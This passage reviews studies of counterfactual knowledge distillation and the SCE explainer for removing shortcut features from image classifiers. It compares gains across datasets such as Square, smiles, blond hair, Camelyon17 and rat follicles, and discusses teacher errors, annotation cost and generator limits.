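The October 2025 study by Bender and colleagues also swapped explainers, but it reports accuracies, which the table converts to gains. Each cell lists the gain from the SCE paper, then the gain calculated from the October study. Both gains are in percent and are for ResNet-18 classifiers.

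| Explainer | Smile with copyright tag | Square | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 0.0 |
| DiME | 3.0 / 22.0 | 9.3 / 0.0 | −3.8 / −15.4 |
| FastDiME | 8.3 / 18.9 | −3.3 / 75.7 | 16.3 / −10.1 |
| SCE | 69.6 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 88.8 | 22.0 / 52.3 |

SCE had the best result in every column of both studies, although ACE nearly tied with it on smiles in the October study, where accuracy after the repair was 79.6% with SCE and 79.4% with ACE. SCE also led when the smile classifier was a vision transformer, with a gain of 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for ACE and about zero for the other two methods.

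The older methods' gains vary so much between the studies that a single result is weak evidence of how well a method works. FastDiME made the classifier for the squares slightly worse in one study and removed three quarters of its errors in the other. The training data may explain part of this difference. In the October study, 2% of the images in each class broke the correlation, but the Camelyon17 images selected for the SCE paper contained no exceptions, so the classifier and the generator had less to learn from.

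Bender and colleagues also measured the gain on Square with each of SCE's mechanisms switched off in turn. The gain fell from 93.4% to 0.0% without the surrogate, to 32.8% without the diffusion model and to 68.7% without the sparsity mechanisms. Without the lock, diversity collapsed but the gain was still 89.9%. This makes sense because Square has only one shortcut, which the first counterfactual already exposes. A classifier with several shortcuts would be a better test of the lock.

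SCE-LITE-HQ, the version with a pretrained generator, has a gain of 47.9% on Camelyon17, while SCE has 22.2% in the same table. Zeid and Bender attribute the difference to the pretrained generator's broader training. They may be right, but SCE reached 52.3% in the October study with a different selection of images and another classifier, so these factors can matter just as much.

A high gain also doesn't prove that the counterfactuals explained anything. On the blond-hair task with gender as the shortcut, Zeid and Bender report gains of 21.7% for DiME, 21.6% for SCE-LITE-HQ and 15.0% for SCE. But only 19.5% of DiME's flips carried over to the copy of the classifier, so most of its images were probably adversarial. Adversarial training uses such images with their original labels, and Stutz and colleagues found that training on natural-looking adversarial examples improves accuracy. DiME's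 images may have repaired the classifier in this way without showing a person what was wrong with it.

### The study on five datasets

In October 2025, Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with other ways of repairing a classifier. They tested the methods on the toy squares, smile classification with a copyright tag as the shortcut, blond-hair classification with gender as the shortcut, Camelyon17 and the rat follicles. For each of the first four, they set the correlation between shortcut and class to 0.96 and used 1,000 images, which gives the same split of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images as in the invented example.

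Size is a naturally occurring shortcut in the follicle dataset, which contains 776 small primordial, 459 large growing, 155 large primordial and 117 small growing follicles. Classifying by size alone would be correct for 82% of them but wrong for every large primordial and small growing follicle.

The study therefore reports the average accuracy of the four groups. CFKD raised it from 51.1% to 94.5% on the squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiles, from 72.7% to 79.1% on blond hair, from 55.3% to 78.7% on Camelyon17, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles.

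Additional images alone do not explain these results. As a control, the researchers used the same diffusion model to make random variations of the training images. This raised the average to 63.1% on smiles and 54.9% on the squares, but had no effect on the other three datasets. They also tested a teacher that accepted or rejected each counterfactual at random, and the accuracy of the squares classifier fell to chance level. Using a human, an oracle or the mask check as the teacher improved this classifier, and the oracle improved it most.

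CFKD also worked when the shortcut matched the class in every training image. Methods that rebalance existing images cannot work in that case because the small groups are empty. More surprisingly, CFKD helped even when the shortcut and the class were uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues take this to mean that it also removed other, unknown shortcuts. Another explanation is that the oracle had learned from more data than the classifier, which improved the classifier's general performance. If so, this could also explain part of the improvement on the biased datasets.

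The benefit was smaller for a classifier built on UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised the average from 67.9% to 70.6% when UNI itself was fine-tuned for the task, and from 70.6% to 75.2% when only one layer on top of it was trained. The second result seems to conflict with Bender and Morik's later remark that SCE doesn't work for classifiers of this kind.

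### Comparison with methods that use group labels

The competing methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equally many images from each group. *Group DRO* trains on all the images but gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.

The *ClArC* methods look for the direction $v$ in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then replaces the features $a$ of every image with

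$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a-z)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average of images without the shortcut. Every image now has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can no longer use it. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a f\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a reproducibility study of these methods. It kept the four symmetric settings and added asymmetric ones, in which the shortcut is evenly spread in one class and follows a 98 to 2 split in the other. All methods started from the same ResNet-18 classifiers, which had 800 images for training and 200 for validation, except on the follicles. These are the average group accuracies in percent, with correct group labels for every method that needs them:

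| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
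| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD ranked first in six of the nine settings and second in two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it lowered accuracy in the weakest group from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. CFKD's lead over DFR on the follicles is too small to mean much, because the test set had only about 150 images.

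The averages also don't show how much of the fault remains. In the symmetric settings, CFKD raised accuracy in the weakest group from 7.3% to 51.2% on smiles and from 38.2% to 52.1% on blond hair, so the repaired classifiers still got about half of that group's images wrong.

The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. In most settings it had only eight images per group. These came from the training set, and the classifier had usually memorized them, which left almost no error to learn from. DFR's developers recommend using new images, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data.

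Group labels are rarely available in practice, so the study also derived them with *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. This worked well only for the squares. For blond hair, SpRAy produced no usable labels, and for symmetric smiles, its labels lowered RR-ClArC's score from 68.7% to 57.0%. CFKD doesn't need group labels, which is probably its greatest practical advantage.

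Sidney Bender, the first author of the SCE paper, took part in both studies, so neither is independent of SCE's developers. He is also an author of the 2023 paper and the SCE-LITE-HQ paper. The April 2026 study adds less new evidence for CFKD than its title suggests, because its CFKD scores for the four symmetric settings and the follicles match the October scores to the decimal and apparently come from the same runs. However, the uncorrected follicle classifier scores 65.9% in the October study and 72.5% in the April study. CFKD's gain on the follicles is thus 53% in October and 41% in April, although the final accuracy is the same.

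### The teacher's work and mistakes

CFKD's competitors had perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues argue put CFKD at a disadvantage, but CFKD had an oracle trained on data without the shortcut. As the 2023 paper points out, anyone who has such data should train the classifier on it directly. The oracle stands in for a human expert, so the results apply in practice only if a person can judge as many images just as reliably.

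Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 per dataset. An expert spending ten seconds on each would need 11 hours for a single round. The expert could instead label the groups or look for real images of the rare combinations, but neither study tests whether that would help more.

The 2023 paper describes a way to spare the expert from judging each image separately. Its method arranges the counterfactuals on a map so that similar changes lie close together, and the expert draws boxes around the clusters that show an invalid strategy. In a test on CelebA, this performed about as well as judging the images one by one. The method only works if the map separates the strategies, which it may not do if the classifier has many.

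Teachers also make mistakes, and these do more damage as the classifier improves. Suppose there are 980 counterfactuals in each round and the teacher is wrong about 10% of them. In the first round, half of the counterfactuals are false. The teacher correctly adds 441 of these but also adds 49 true ones with the wrong label, so 10% of the new labels are wrong. By a later round, perhaps only 98 are false. The teacher then correctly adds 88 of these but also adds 88 true ones with the wrong label, so half of the new labels are wrong.

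The 2023 version, which adds every counterfactual with the label the teacher chooses, would keep the error at 10% in both rounds. Stopping early is safer with the later algorithm. Delzer and Bender ran only one round, mainly because further rounds brought little improvement for the computing time they took.

### Many classes and shortcuts the generator can't draw

All these experiments have two classes. With nine classes, each image has eight possible targets. At the 32 seconds per image that Zeid and Bender measured for SCE, generating 4,000 counterfactuals takes about 36 hours on one graphics processor, and covering all eight targets would take 12 days. Delzer and Bender see this as an obstacle to using CFKD on such tasks. One could restrict the search to pairs of classes that the classifier often confuses, but this would miss a shortcut between two other classes.

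CFKD also can't remove a shortcut that the generator can't draw. If a generator always erases small hospital markers, no counterfactual will show a healthy lung with the wrong hospital's marker. The teacher never sees such an image to reject, so feedback accuracy can reach 100% while the classifier still relies on the marker.

An oracle can have a similar blind spot if its own training data contain an unnoticed shortcut. It then accepts counterfactuals that change the shortcut, and the repaired classifier still relies on it. A perfectly balanced selection from the 1,507 follicle images would contain at most 468 images, so an oracle trained on it would have little data to learn from.

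It is therefore worth collecting a few real images of each combination the counterfactuals exposed and keeping them out of both training and feedback. Fifty photographs of blond men would be enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 40% to 70%.
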